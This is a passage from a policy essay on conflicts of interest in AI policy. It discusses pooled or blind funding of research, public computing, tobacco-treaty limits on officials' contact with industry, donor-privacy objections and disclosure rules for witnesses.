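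These terms don't stop a company from picking researchers who already agree with it. A researcher named Haslam discussed this problem in medical research in an interview for Healio's *Industry-funded meta-analyses more likely to have favorable conclusions* (2023). Haslam suggested that independent administrators could take companies' money for a specific question, invite proposals and choose the teams. A blind version would also keep the donors' names from the researchers. The companies might still choose the question, though, and Haslam thought it more realistic to rely on editors and reviewers to catch biased conclusions.

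Pooling the money weakens each donor's threat to withdraw. If eight AI companies each paid $5 million a year into a $40 million pool, one that disliked a finding could withdraw only an eighth of the money, whereas Anthropic could close its $200 million fund by itself. Under a compulsory levy, no company could withdraw its share. Safety donors could pay into the same pool if they accepted that some of their money would go to scientists who think the risks are small.

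OpenAI's recent support for research on children has some of these features. In November 2026 it pledged $2 million to a shared research network, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reported that the teams will control their own conclusions and publish negative findings. The researchers still know who gave the money, and OpenAI can decline to give more.

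Public computing centres let researchers run experiments without asking a company for credits. They are most useful for work on open-weight models, because researchers who want to study the internals of a closed model still need its developer's permission. Public computing would help both researchers looking for dangers and those who expect to find few. Nvidia would also benefit, because it would probably sell the chips.

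### Limits on officials' contact with industry

Governments have gone furthest with such rules on tobacco. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires members to protect health policy from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which members adopted in 2008, apply to all branches of government. They tell officials to deal with the industry "only when and to the extent strictly necessary" to regulate it, as quoted in *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons*. Following this advice can be fairly simple. The Norwegian government's *Limiting interactions with the tobacco industry* advises officials to ask for topics in advance, keep to the agenda and never meet industry representatives alone.

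Most governments have done little of what the guidelines recommend. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, checked 155 countries against 24 recommendations and found that they had carried out only 16 per cent of them by January 2015. The true figure may be higher, because many countries reported badly. New measures usually covered only health ministries and seldom mentioned third parties acting for the industry. *'They have a right to participate as a stakeholder'* (Hirpa, Ralston and colleagues, 2022) reports that officials outside the health sector in Ethiopia had barely heard of the article.

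More recent results are mixed. Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* found that scores had worsened in 46 countries and improved in 34 over two years, and that only 14 of the 100 countries it covered had a register of tobacco lobbyists. Anti-tobacco campaigners compile the index with funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation, as Assunta (2025) acknowledges. Britain's score improved slightly, but the British team had to send hundreds of freedom-of-information requests to calculate it, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Launch of UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025*.

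The best recent evidence on how the article works in practice comes from India. Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*, held discussions with 258 officials and campaigners in 17 states that had adopted their own versions of it. Only six of the states had an oversight committee that had met or acted. Participants still thought that visible interference had fallen and that the policies had helped some agencies refuse the industry's money, though hidden interference may not have fallen. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* credits the article with helping Britain adopt strong tobacco laws, but warns that the industry increasingly works through third parties and front groups. When rules limit contact with a company but not with its allies, those allies become more useful to the company.

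A similar ban on unnecessary contact would work badly for AI. The tobacco guidelines are based on an "irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health, whereas some AI providers have supported safety laws, and officials need developers to explain what their models can do. A better rule would require officials to disclose their meetings and any draft text they receive, whether from OpenAI, a startup association or a safety charity. If Governor Hochul's office had done this, New Yorkers could have seen who, if anyone, asked it to narrow the RAISE Act's duty to report stolen models.

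### Donor privacy and other objections

The main legal objection is that people have a right to support a cause privately. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a Californian rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names. The state was supposed to keep the names confidential, but it had accidentally put almost 2,000 of the donor forms online. The court held that the rule burdened freedom of association and was not narrowly tailored to the state's aim of preventing fraud. California had collected names from tens of thousands of charities and hardly ever used them to start an investigation.

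A rule for witnesses could be much narrower, applying only to organisations that choose to address a particular bill and only to funders with money at stake. That gives it a better chance in court, though it would make the names public, which California never intended to do. The privacy argument is also stronger for people than for companies. An OpenAI employee who gives $5,000 to a group that wants to restrict OpenAI may reasonably fear for their job. Exempting small gifts from individuals would protect such donors, and legislators would lose little information.

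OpenAI has demanded to know who funds its critics. It sent subpoenas to Encode and several other small groups that opposed its move to a for-profit structure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned shares in its competitors. The question is fair, but a subpoena from a rich company can frighten a small charity and cost it a lot in legal fees. A disclosure rule could require both sides to reveal such interests without a lawsuit.

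Small groups could also struggle with the paperwork. A $10,000 threshold would have spared Camp Diva, the one-employee charity that AT&T asked for help. But it would also have hidden AT&T's gift of about $1,000 a year, unless that was more than 5 per cent of the charity's income. A legislature could keep the burden low by asking witnesses one question about funders with a stake in the bill and leaving large funders, which have accountants, to trace the money.

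The last objection is that opponents will attack the funder instead of answering the argument. The clinicians who rated the fictional drug study lower were told about its authors' ties, not about any mistake in it. Trusting it somewhat less was reasonable, because a reader can't check everything a drug company did. Claims about a bill are often easier to check. If a startup association says that an audit bill would apply to its members, a legislator can check that against the bill's definitions, whoever funds the association.
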